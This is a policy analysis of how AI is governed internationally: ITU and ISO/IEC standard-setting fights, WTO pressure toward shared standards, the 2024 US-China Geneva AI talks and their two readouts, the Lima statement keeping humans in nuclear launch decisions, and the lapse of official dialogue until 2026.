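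Engineers working outside the UN write many of the AI standards that companies use. In 2017 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up a joint committee on AI, SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, one for each country. China's is a government agency, while the American National Standards Institute is a private organisation that also runs the committee's secretariat. The committee first met in Beijing in April 2018, and its first chair worked for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company.

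A draft passes its main vote if at least two thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it, so no single country can block it. SC 42 produced a standard vocabulary for AI in 2022 and a standard on how organisations should manage their AI systems in 2023. Americans and Chinese worked on both together with little publicity. An outside auditor can check whether a company meets the 2023 standard, but the standard does not set the score at which a model becomes dangerous, so a company could pass by having sound procedures for assessing risk.

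### Three quarrels over the ITU's reach

In December 2012 governments met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, the ITU's other binding treaty, which dated from 1988 and dealt mainly with telephone traffic between countries. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted the new text to recognise a role for governments in running the internet. The United States and its allies wanted the internet left out. Companies, engineers and non-governmental bodies already managed most of its technical affairs, and the Americans feared that governments would use a treaty to justify censorship.

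The Russian-led group withdrew its most far-reaching proposal, leaving a fairly mild draft. It had articles on network security and unsolicited bulk messages, and its opening article excluded content from the treaty's scope. An attached non-binding resolution invited governments to discuss internet matters at the ITU. Near the end, delegates voted 77 to 33, with eight abstentions, to add a line on states' right of access to international telecommunication services. The ITU usually avoids votes on such questions. The American delegation announced that it could not sign, and others followed. In Dubai, 89 states signed and 55 of those entitled to sign did not.

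Fiona Alexander, a former US Commerce Department official, has written for CEPA, a Washington policy institute, that Moscow and Beijing "teamed up with Arab authoritarians" at Dubai. Her description fits the proposals better than the signatories, which included Brazil, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea. None of those four had an obvious wish for a censored internet. Many developing countries thought that the ITU, where they had a vote, was a fair place to discuss a network that mattered to them. Some of the same countries will have a view on where AI standards should be set.

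After the split, the 89 signatories could move to the new text while the United States and its allies kept the old one, because under the ITU Constitution a revised treaty enters into force only for states that consent to it. A government that signs the treaty and then stays silent for three years after it takes effect normally counts as having consented. A majority at the ITU can therefore adopt a treaty over the objections of the United States or China, but it cannot bind either country without that country's consent.

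The other two quarrels concerned voluntary standards. By 2019 Chinese companies, including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom, were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. Human rights lawyers objected that some drafts specified uses for the equipment, such as police checks on people in public places, as well as how it should work. They also complained that few people from outside industry and government attended the meetings. The companies could reasonably reply that they made much of the equipment and that anyone else could have joined the study groups and submitted a draft. Although these standards are voluntary, governments with few engineers of their own often adopt ITU standards as policy, which gives Chinese manufacturers whose cameras already match them an advantage in selling to those governments.

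In September 2019 Huawei, with backing from Chinese state carriers and the industry ministry, also asked the ITU to begin work on "New IP", a replacement for the protocol that carries data across the internet. Huawei argued that the existing design could not guarantee delays short enough for remote surgery or holographic calls. The Internet Engineering Task Force, the open body of engineers that maintains the existing protocol, replied that it could be extended and that the ITU should not start a rival. Western governments worried that the new design would make it easier for a state to cut off particular users. They refused to agree to the work, and by the end of 2020 the proposal had stalled in the study groups, though some of its ideas later returned under other names.

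Houlin Zhao, a Chinese engineer, was the ITU's secretary-general throughout these two disputes, holding the post from 2015 until the end of 2022. The secretary-general has no vote on a standard, though some American commentators took Zhao's nationality as a sign that Beijing controlled the agency. New IP failed during his tenure because enough members opposed it, and similar opposition would also defeat an American proposal.

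### What holds the agencies back

The ITU's mandate is the most basic limit. Its Constitution directs the standards sector to study "technical, operating and tariff questions" in telecommunications. Members can stretch this to cover AI that runs on networks or a format for labelling generated video, but they would have to stretch it much further to cover a rule on which models a laboratory may release. A study group may approve texts only on its assigned topics. Amending the Constitution takes two thirds of the voting delegations at a Plenipotentiary Conference, and the change then applies only among states that ratify it. UNESCO's wider remit lets it address almost any ethical question about AI, but in correspondingly general terms.

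Consensus causes delay and also affects what members propose. An engineer who knows that one government will block a definition of "dangerous capability" will probably propose a glossary instead. *AI Governance Beyond 2025*, a student report from the Geneva Graduate Institute (Goel, Nilkanth and Singh, 2025), found that agencies such as the ITU had taken on AI without changing how they work, and that their old procedures were too slow for it. The report relies on only three interviews, but the ITU's own rules support much of its criticism. Consensus still has an advantage, because if the United States and China have both accepted a text, neither can easily dismiss it as the other's invention.

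The agencies also cannot make anyone comply. Jakhu's account of the Radio Regulations shows that this is true even of a binding treaty, and the ITU has still less power to enforce a Recommendation, which is not binding. ICAO does audit its members' safety oversight and publish results, which other governments can act on. An agency overseeing AI would need to inspect evidence about a model's abilities, but that evidence is on a company's servers, and neither the United States nor China has given a UN body the right to inspect it.

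Even with such access, the agencies would lack the staff to use it. Goel and colleagues describe a widespread lack of in-house AI expertise across the UN, and the United Nations white paper, which came from the agencies themselves, recommended that they build it up. At the ITU, this shortage matters less for ordinary standards, because the members' engineers write the texts and the staff mostly organise the meetings. It would matter a great deal for testing like CAISI's work on GLM-5.2, because an agency without expert staff has to rely on what companies and governments tell it.

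Larger members can also influence the agencies through their funding. Under the ITU Constitution, each state chooses how much to contribute. A state can normally cut its share by no more than 15% from one four-year period to the next, and it loses its vote if its arrears reach two years' dues. These rules slow cuts but do not prevent them. UNESCO lost funding more abruptly in 2011, when its members admitted Palestine and American law required Washington to stop paying its dues, which had made up more than a fifth of the budget. The United States lost its vote two years later. By the time of the latest US withdrawal, the American share was about 8%, so UNESCO has less to lose now, partly because it learned to manage without US money.

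The companies that build advanced models need not take part. A laboratory may join the ITU's standards sector, send engineers to an SC 42 delegation, or do neither, and even if it takes part it may ignore the result. Phone companies had a strong reason to attend, because a phone that did not follow the common standard could not reach other people's phones. AI laboratories lack that reason, because a model that has skipped a safety test works just as well with other software. Laboratories that do attend may shape the tests to suit their own products, and Goel and colleagues warn of such capture. But without them, few people in the study group would have worked on the systems they were writing tests for.

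### How voluntary standards become compulsory

Supporters of the agencies reply that these limits matter less than they seem, because many voluntary standards become binding in practice. The ITU says its Recommendations are not mandatory until governments adopt them in national law, but that compliance is high anyway. For example, international telephone numbers follow an ITU Recommendation. No treaty forces a country to use it, but a phone company that invented its own numbering could not receive calls from abroad.

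Public buyers can have much the same effect. A health ministry, for example, might buy AI software only from companies certified under the SC 42 management standard. A seller may then follow the standard for all its customers, since running two sets of procedures costs more than running one. The WTO's agreement on government procurement encourages such requirements, because the agreement's members must base technical specifications on international standards where these exist and suit the purpose. The United States belongs to the agreement, but China does not.

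Legislators can go further by writing a standard into law, or by treating a company that follows it as having met a legal duty. The European Union has used the second method for decades with machinery and toys, and its AI Act of 2024 does the same with European standards for high-risk AI. Companies may prove compliance another way, but following the standard is usually cheaper and safer.

International trade law puts some pressure on countries to use international standards. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), including the United States and China, are bound by its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. For example, if a country requires safety tests for AI in imported medical scanners and a relevant international standard for such tests already exists, the country must use that standard as a basis for its rule. Article 2.4 allows an exception if the standard would be ineffective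 or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. If the country does use the standard, other members must start by presuming, under Article 2.5, that the rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A country that prefers its own test may have to defend the choice before a WTO panel.

A voluntary UN standard can count against a government in a trade dispute, as the European Union learned in a case about tinned fish. EU rules let traders sell only one species as "sardines", and Peru exported a different one. But a voluntary standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of two UN agencies, allowed other species to carry the name with a qualifying word such as "Pacific". Peru complained, and in 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the EU should have used the Codex standard as a basis for its regulation. The EU changed the regulation the following year.

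This is the best argument for taking technical committees seriously, and it helps explain why the United States objected to surveillance standards that it could have ignored at home. But the argument applies only partly to AI. The agreement covers goods, so it would apply more readily to a scanner containing AI than to a chatbot offered online, which counts as a service and falls under looser rules. The agreement does not oblige a country to regulate anything. National security is one of the legitimate aims that can justify departing from an international standard, and both governments describe advanced AI as a security matter. WTO enforcement has also weakened. Since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases because the United States has blocked new appointments, so a government that loses before a panel can leave the case unresolved by appealing.

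## The Geneva talks of May 2024

At the ITU, either the United States or China could delay a standard on dangerous AI, so the two governments would have to agree with each other first. They had held no official talks on the subject when President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 and agreed to start some. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but held no second round while Biden was in office.

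### The agreement at Woodside

China described the agreement in more general terms than the United States did, as talks on AI rather than on its dangers. The White House said in one sentence that the leaders had agreed their governments should hold talks on making AI safer and on the "risks of advanced AI systems" (The American Presidency Project, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2023). Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) mentioned neither risk nor safety. *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023) pointed out that the official Chinese statement was also vaguer than the American one. That statement put AI in a list with subjects such as counter-narcotics.

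Matt Sheehan, who wrote the AI part of that commentary, advised Washington to begin by exchanging information and good practice instead of seeking a binding agreement. He thought each country's own regulations would do more than a treaty to change how companies build AI. He also warned that Chinese agencies were competing to represent the country. The Cyberspace Administration had written the domestic rules and led the drafting of Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, and the Ministry of Science and Technology had led the delegation to a British summit on AI safety, but Beijing put neither in charge at Geneva.

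### What Washington ruled out

The two sides took six months to arrange the meeting. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, discussed it with the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, in Bangkok in January 2024. Magnier reported in *China-US talks in Bangkok yield ‘useful’ discussions on Taiwan, other issues* that they made progress towards holding a dialogue in the spring. In April Wang and Secretary of State Antony Blinken agreed in Beijing to hold the talks, as Martina and Hunnicutt reported in *UPDATE 1-US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

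Han (2024) wrote in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* that officials also discussed the agenda several times. The two sides wanted to discuss different things. In April the Institute for China-America Studies, a Washington think tank, had predicted that the Americans would concentrate on managing the most advanced and risky models, while the Chinese would prefer to discuss developing AI together.

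On Friday 10 May American officials told reporters that the Geneva talks would involve no technical collaboration and no joint frontier research (research on the most advanced systems). They said the government's "technology protection policies" were not up for negotiation and that they expected no joint statement or other "deliverables", according to Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024). An official also said that Washington was open to starting a channel to discuss those policies, Han reported.

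Beijing most wanted to change those technology policies. Since October 2022 the United States had restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and in August 2023 Biden had ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI. Shortly before the talks, Reuters had reported that his administration was also planning to restrict Chinese access to the models behind products such as ChatGPT.

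The talks would be limited to an exchange of views, with officials comparing how they defined "risk" and "safety", explaining their domestic policies and discussing international governance. The State Department had been pressing China and Russia to declare, as the United States had, that only humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but an official would not say whether this would have priority in Geneva. Election interference linked to China was not formally on the agenda, though another official thought it might come up.

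Both governments had reasons to attend talks that would produce no agreement. The Americans said, in remarks quoted by NY1 (2024), that they wanted to reduce the risk of miscalculation and unintended conflict. An American official also said that other countries would find Washington's approach to AI more credible if they saw the United States engaging seriously with China. Tong Zhao, of the Carnegie Endowment, told Han that Beijing similarly wanted to look like a responsible power, and that it also hoped to gain insight and influence.

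### Who attended

The Japan Times (2024) reported that about nine officials from each side talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel. The leaders of the American delegation were Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security on the White House's National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Their delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department.

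Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the other side. The Chinese readout, which the newsletter Geopolitechs published with an English translation, lists five other bodies:

- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the Cyberspace Administration
- the National Development and Reform Commission, which is the state's economic planning agency
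- the office of the Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission

American officials had told reporters that the planning agency would co-lead the delegation, but the readout names it only as a participant.

Neither readout lists a defence ministry or any part of the armed forces. The lists name only institutions and leading officials, so an officer on loan to another body could have attended, but there is no sign in them that either military took part in its own right. The two militaries were meeting separately, because the presidents had also agreed at Woodside to restore military contacts. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) mentions one such meeting at the Pentagon in January.

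A Brookings Institution article on how the two countries could reduce urgent AI risks describes the Geneva meeting as focused on military applications. That seems doubtful, given who attended and that neither readout mentions weapons. Zhao had not expected the officials to discuss military uses in depth. They did touch on the subject, however. The Japan Times reported that both sides stressed that they wanted to prevent a computer from starting a nuclear war.

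According to several American accounts, the two delegations were mismatched. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the United States brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI* reports that Rush Doshi, a former White House official, thought Beijing had limited the talks by sending its Foreign Ministry instead of a technical agency.

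The published lists only partly support this complaint. China sent representatives from its science ministry, its industry ministry and its internet regulator, but a ministry's name doesn't show whether it sent an engineer or someone from its international office, so Singer may still be right about the individuals. The choice of Yang as leader is clearer evidence. The Foreign Ministry's arms-control department normally handles negotiations on global AI governance, but Beijing gave the lead to the department responsible for relations with the United States. Geopolitechs inferred that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of those relations, with AI safety secondary.

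### What each side raised

The Americans had planned to describe their requirements for safety tests and the voluntary commitments they had obtained from leading AI companies, according to Keaten (2024), in *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence*. They also wanted to discuss loss of control. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four people who attended, who said that the American delegation had arrived with high hopes and that the Chinese dismissed its concerns about runaway AI as academic. The four are unnamed and were looking back two years, but Singer describes much the same gap.

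China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that Chinese officials wanted the United States to reverse its tightening limits on technology and proposed joint research and development projects. Four days earlier, the Americans had publicly ruled out both.

Experts on each side also doubted that the other country was serious about regulation. Geopolitechs, whose author had attended several discussions on AI governance in the preceding months, reported that American experts kept asking whether China would guard against AI that could help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Many Chinese experts cared more about their country's right to develop AI. Some thought China was already ahead on regulation, because its companies had to watermark AI-generated material, check that their training data was legal and carry out safety evaluations. They thought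 the American system relied on companies' promises and an executive order that might not survive the November election. If the Chinese officials in Geneva agreed, an American presentation about voluntary commitments would not have reassured them.

### The two readouts

Both governments published readouts on 15 May. The National Security Council issued the American one (The American Presidency Project, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI*, 2024), and Yang's department posted the Chinese one on its WeChat account.

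| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the meeting | Talks on AI risk and safety | First meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
| AI risk and safety | The two sides exchanged perspectives on safety and risk management. The United States wants systems to be safe, secure and trustworthy. | The two sides presented their views on risks and governance. Both recognised that AI brings opportunities and risks. |
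| "Misuse" of AI | The United States raised concerns about misuse, "including by the PRC" (China). | No mention |
| US restrictions on China | No mention | China took a stern position against American restrictions and pressure. |
| Role of the UN | No mention. The United States wants to keep building "global consensus". | The UN should be the main channel. China will work with others on a global framework and standards. |
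| What comes next | The United States sees a need to keep lines of communication open. | Both sides will keep carrying out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco. |

The two readouts are most similar on risk, but only the Chinese one records a shared view, and that view is very general. The English translations make the agreement look slightly wider than it was. The Chinese text says that the officials also discussed other issues of concern to each side, which Geopolitechs and Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) both translated as issues of "mutual concern". The original wording could also describe a meeting in which each side only raised its own complaints.

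In the American readout, Watson also wrote that the two presidents had affirmed at Woodside the need to convene government experts, but the White House's November summary of that meeting had mentioned only government talks. If American officials believed that Xi had promised to send experts, their disappointment with Yang's delegation is easier to understand. Neither government had included such a promise in its published account of the summit.

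Watson did not explain what she meant by "misuse", as Keaten and Chan (2024) noted in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, and the Chinese readout omits the accusation. Geopolitechs took "misuse" to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses. At the briefing on 10 May, however, an American official had complained that China's rapid use of AI in its civilian, military and national security sectors undermined the security of the United States and its allies. The two countries would have to agree on which of these practices a norm against misuse covered, and China regards much of its surveillance as ordinary policing.

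The American readout also omits the restrictions on China. This fits with Washington's refusal to negotiate over them, since mentioning China's protest might have suggested that Washington would bargain. The restrictions were the main story in Beijing, where Global Times, a state newspaper, quoted Chinese scholars who blamed them for holding back cooperation on AI.

The two texts differ less on the UN than they appear to. In its readout, China favours the UN as the main forum. Watson did not mention the organisation, but her phrases "safe, secure, and trustworthy" and "sustainable development" both come from the title of a General Assembly resolution on AI that the United States had led in March and China had co-sponsored. The United States was willing to use the UN to spread principles but had not accepted it as the place to write a global framework, and the American text does not use the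 words "rules" and "standards".

### Why no joint statement or second date followed

The simplest reason there was no joint statement is that neither side had planned one. Drafting one would also have been difficult. Beijing would probably have wanted a reference to the UN's role, and perhaps to the restrictions, while Washington would have wanted something specific about advanced models. They could have agreed on the sentence about opportunities and risks, but it would not have committed either side to anything.

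The lack of a date for another meeting is harder to explain, because both governments seemed to favour one. Geopolitechs read the two readouts as a sign that a second round was likely. In June Nathaniel Fick, the American ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said the United States was interested in continuing and suggested exchanging information on how to align advanced AI systems with human values. Neither readout gives a reason for not setting a date, and the presidents' published accounts of their Woodside meeting had not promised a series of talks.

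The most likely obstacle is that neither side had much to offer the other. China wanted relief from the chip controls, and Singer writes that the United States rejected a trade of "chips for safety" in 2024. Without such a trade, Beijing had little reason to resume talks soon about risks that its officials reportedly considered academic. The American election made delay even more attractive. A week after the meeting, Manoj Harjani warned in RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) that a second Trump administration might suspend the talks.

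### A failure or a first meeting

Ryan Hass, who advised President Barack Obama on China, called the talks "shambolic" on a Brookings Institution podcast, *From Geneva* (2026). He blamed poor diplomatic preparation, which he said left the two sides with different expectations of the agenda and the outcome. Singer says more mildly that the meeting "failed to deliver meaningful progress". Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes more generally that past efforts at an AI safety dialogue turned into airings of grievances or stalled over unrelated issues.

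Hass is right about the result, but his explanation is less convincing. The two sides had spent months on the agenda, and a think tank had described their disagreement in print a month before the meeting. American officials then announced that they would not negotiate over what China wanted most. The Chinese raised it anyway, presumably to put their objection on the record. With better preparation, the two governments might have found a narrower subject that worried them both, such as attacks by terrorists or criminals, but they would still have disagreed over chips.

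Other writers think a first meeting could do little more than set out positions. Sullivan, whose staff helped to lead the talks, concedes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the talks produced no significant results. He still considers the meeting an important step and says both sides identified critical areas of risk for further work, though he does not list them. Harjani thought the two countries had set a low bar but established a precedent. Geopolitechs called the meeting a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" and counted even that as a success, given how tense relations were. The Geneva talks roughly met Sheehan's 2023 standard for a first round, which was to exchange views before seeking commitments.

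In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* attributes that agreement to the Geneva talks. This is doubtful, because Sullivan says the nuclear statement took more than a year to negotiate, so work on it must have begun by the time of the Woodside summit, at least six months before Geneva. The Geneva talks may have helped, especially if both delegations spoke of preventing an accidental nuclear war, but the presidents might well have reached the same agreement without them.

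The incident channel of September 2026 has an even weaker connection to Geneva. At Woodside, Xi and his foreign minister had already appeared serious about wanting an emergency line for AI, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. Neither readout from Geneva mentions one. The two governments later took up the idea under a different American president, with the Treasury leading instead of the White House and the State Department.

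Harjani's precedent did not hold either. The Chinese readout of 2024 called the Geneva talks the "first meeting" of an intergovernmental dialogue, which implied that others would follow. Two years later, after Trump visited Beijing, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the presidents had agreed to "launch" an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to AFP's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Beijing was describing a new process rather than a second meeting of the old one. Reading the Geneva talks as a first meeting explains why the officials agreed nothing in May 2024, but not why the Biden administration held no second round in its remaining eight months.

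After one round, the 2026 talks had got further than the Geneva talks. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that on 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was in place, the next meeting might follow in two months, and the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of serious AI incidents. Hass might credit better preparation. In July, Quartz (2026) had reported that China wanted technical engagement instead of political talks and would spend a month deciding which ministries to send, almost the reverse of the American complaint about the 2024 talks.

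But the risks had also become harder to dismiss. In 2024 the Americans had been trying to persuade Chinese officials that such dangers were real. Singer points out that by 2026 Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, had built its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, said the results were similar to what his company had found.

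## The 2024 nuclear statement and the lapse in official talks

President Biden met Xi for the last time in office on 16 November 2024, during a summit of Pacific economies in Lima. They agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks six months earlier had produced no agreed text. After Lima, the two governments held no official talks on AI risk until September 2026, although academics, scientists and former officials from both countries kept meeting.

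### The wording

In the White House readout, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the same words, except that the presidents "stressed" the need. Neither version of the sentence mentions AI, but the rest of the paragraph is about AI in both texts.

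The American readout adds that the leaders wanted to consider the risks carefully and develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese readout omitted this and the leaders' agreement to address the risks of AI systems, but kept the parts about cooperation and benefits. About three and a half hours later, the ministry posted a second account by its spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which included both points in nearly the same words as the American readout. Someone who read only the first Chinese text would conclude that Xi had agreed to nothing on military AI beyond the nuclear sentence.

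Sullivan later called this a joint statement, but the agreement consists of matching sentences in separate readouts. Kimmel says the two governments launched a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024, but none of the three published accounts of the Lima meeting mentions one.

### What Washington had asked for

American requests became narrower over time. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a paper to the UN promising to keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to the sensors and analysis that a leader relies on. John Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the 2022 paper did not mention AI. He adds that the State Department put similar wording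 into its draft declaration on military AI, but the final version did not mention nuclear weapons.

In a June 2023 speech, Sullivan proposed a global accord to bar AI from authorising the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. Before the Woodside summit that November, news reports suggested that Washington wanted a similar pledge from Xi, or at least a formal dialogue on the subject. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* concluded that China would not yet commit.

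Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, repeated the request in public on 2 May 2024, twelve days before the Geneva talks. The Japan Times (2024) reported that he would welcome a statement from China and Russia matching those of the United States, Britain and France. Fox News quoted him as saying, "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI." By then his request covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Beijing accepted this in Lima.

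It is unclear why Beijing accepted. That September it had declined to endorse a text with similar language at a summit on military AI in Seoul. When a reporter in Lima asked what had changed, Sullivan said the reporter would have to ask the Chinese, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden’s Meeting* (2024). Beijing may have found it easier to agree on a sentence with the United States alone than to join a document that other countries had drafted.

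### What the sentence leaves out

American doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions. Staff manage the forces, plan for their use, monitor possible threats, advise on the decision and carry out the order. The Lima sentence covers only the decision.

Suppose an early-warning program mistakes a routine rocket launch for an attack, and a second program that drafts options recommends firing back before the missiles land. The president has a few minutes and no independent way to check either program, so he gives the order. His government has still kept to the Lima statement, because a human made the decision.

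Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani describe errors of this kind in RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications). They warn that people in a crisis may defer to a machine because its advice looks precise and neutral. Developers would also struggle to make such software reliable, because militaries share little of the data needed to train it. The danger is greatest for a country prepared to launch on warning, before enemy missiles arrive. The United States keeps that option open, and the Pentagon says China is developing it.

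Conventional systems can affect nuclear decisions too. Shanahan gives the example of software that tracks missile submarines and mobile launchers. It would not be part of anyone's nuclear command, but a country that feared losing its missiles to a surprise attack would have more reason to fire them early. China would probably worry more about this, since it has about 600 warheads to America's 3,700, according to the RSIS paper. The Lima statement addresses such systems only in its line about being "prudent and responsible", which sets no limit. Two years later, Bessent claimed that a wider understanding on military AI had been reached in Shenzhen.

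The presidents also provided no way to verify compliance. Sullivan has written that algorithms cannot be counted as missiles and warheads can. Inspectors would need to see launch procedures, which both governments keep among their most closely guarded secrets, and engineers could change the software after the inspectors left.

It is hard to tell how much these systems already use AI. According to the RSIS paper, both countries have been exploring it. Shanahan saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its nuclear command, though he considered indirect use almost certain. But he quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making". Cotton added that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. Cotton's plan is compatible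 with the Lima sentence, though it seems to go further than Shanahan's reassurance suggests.

### Whether the promise cost anything

The obvious objection to the promise is that neither president intended to give AI control of nuclear weapons anyway. The United States had already made the same promise publicly, and Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI that control. As far as is known, neither military had to change its procedures.

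Sullivan answers that "with the Chinese government, there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit". He writes that Chinese officials are suspicious of American proposals to reduce risk, and that Beijing had to distance itself from Moscow to agree, because Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, he said that the Chinese naturally saw American proposals to restrict a capability as a trap. This shows that the sentence was difficult to negotiate and that agreeing to it may have done Beijing slight diplomatic harm, but not that it made anyone safer.

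A better defence is that stating an existing practice makes a later departure easier to see. A Chinese general who proposed automatic retaliation would now contradict what Xi agreed to in Lima, and American diplomats could point that out. Chinese diplomats could do the same if an American proposed it. The promise may also ease suspicion. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) called it helpful because it reduced concern that major nuclear powers might automate launch decisions. Shanahan thinks that merely believing a rival is automating them could be destabilising.

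This defence works for published doctrine, but much less well for secret systems. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as Perimeter, to send launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders. The public abroad learned of it only in the early 1990s. Critics could then have quoted a promise like the one in Lima against the Soviet Union, but the promise would not have helped them discover the system.

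### No official talks in 2025

Sullivan said "No, obviously not" when asked in Lima whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the AI agreement. During the transition he advised the incoming team to continue the dialogue. He recalled that they took a "far more laissez-faire" view and did not seem particularly interested.

No official US-China meeting on AI risk appears to have taken place in 2025. In May 2026, Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* described the Geneva talks as the only intergovernmental AI dialogue so far. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, dated the last such dialogue to May 2024. Xiao Qian is deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and has taken part in the unofficial talks. Quartz, citing Reuters, reported that the talks planned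 for September 2026 would be the first under Trump. Officials could have raised the subject privately, but neither government has said they did.

The two governments did talk about AI chips. Bessent and He Lifeng, who would co-chair the AI dialogue in 2026, met for five rounds of trade talks between May and October 2025. Biden's officials had refused to trade chips for cooperation on safety. The Trump administration was willing to bargain with chips, but it wanted minerals in return. In July 2025 it let the American company Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on rare-earth magnets.

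The new administration also changed policy at home. On his first day Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, as some Chinese experts had expected. The Commerce Department later dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI. Trump's officials generally saw AI as a race that the United States had to win. As late as May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said there was almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI.

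Biden's officials had not held a second round of talks either, so Trump does not bear all the responsibility for the lapse. In November 2024 they gathered a network of government AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China. People outside government suggested ways to continue. In April 2025 *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper on the website of Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suggested an official dialogue on military AI that would build on the Lima statement. Neither government started such a dialogue that year.

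### The two action plans of July 2025

Both governments published AI action plans in the same week. The American plan, dated 23 July, names China as a rival and does not propose talks with Beijing. One of its headings calls for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. The plan says that the UN, the ITU and similar organisations have promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It recommends that American diplomats resist authoritarian influence in these bodies. It also calls for stricter enforcement of chip controls, and for CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

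Premier Li Qiang presented the Chinese plan in Shanghai on 26 July. It treats the UN as the main channel for governing AI and supports the expert panel and global dialogue that UN members were then negotiating. It also gives the ITU and the other international standards bodies a large role. The plan does not name the United States, but Li appeared to refer to it in his speech when he warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

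The American plan therefore treats the institutions that the Chinese plan seeks to strengthen as contested ground. The two are closer on testing. The American plan directs CAISI to assess whether advanced models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, and the Chinese plan calls for a system of risk testing and sharing information about threats. Officials could have used these passages as an agenda for talks. According to the RSIS paper, neither plan deals with AI in nuclear command, and the Chinese one does not mention military uses. The paper says it is unclear whether the two governments overlooked the subject or preferred to stay vague.

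### AI at the Busan meeting

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, for the first time since Trump's return to office. According to the official Chinese account, as summarised in MLex's *Xi, Trump agree to deepen economic ties, advance trade consensus* (2025), the two sides agreed to expand exchanges in areas such as AI and efforts against money laundering. The White House's list of results, published two days later, covered rare earths, soybeans and fentanyl but did not include an AI dialogue. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed chips.

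The Busan line did not lead quickly to talks. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences was still calling for the two governments to revive their official dialogue, according to AI Safety in China. Sullivan published a similar appeal that month. Washington's attitude changed in the spring of 2026, after the American company Anthropic built Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

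### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

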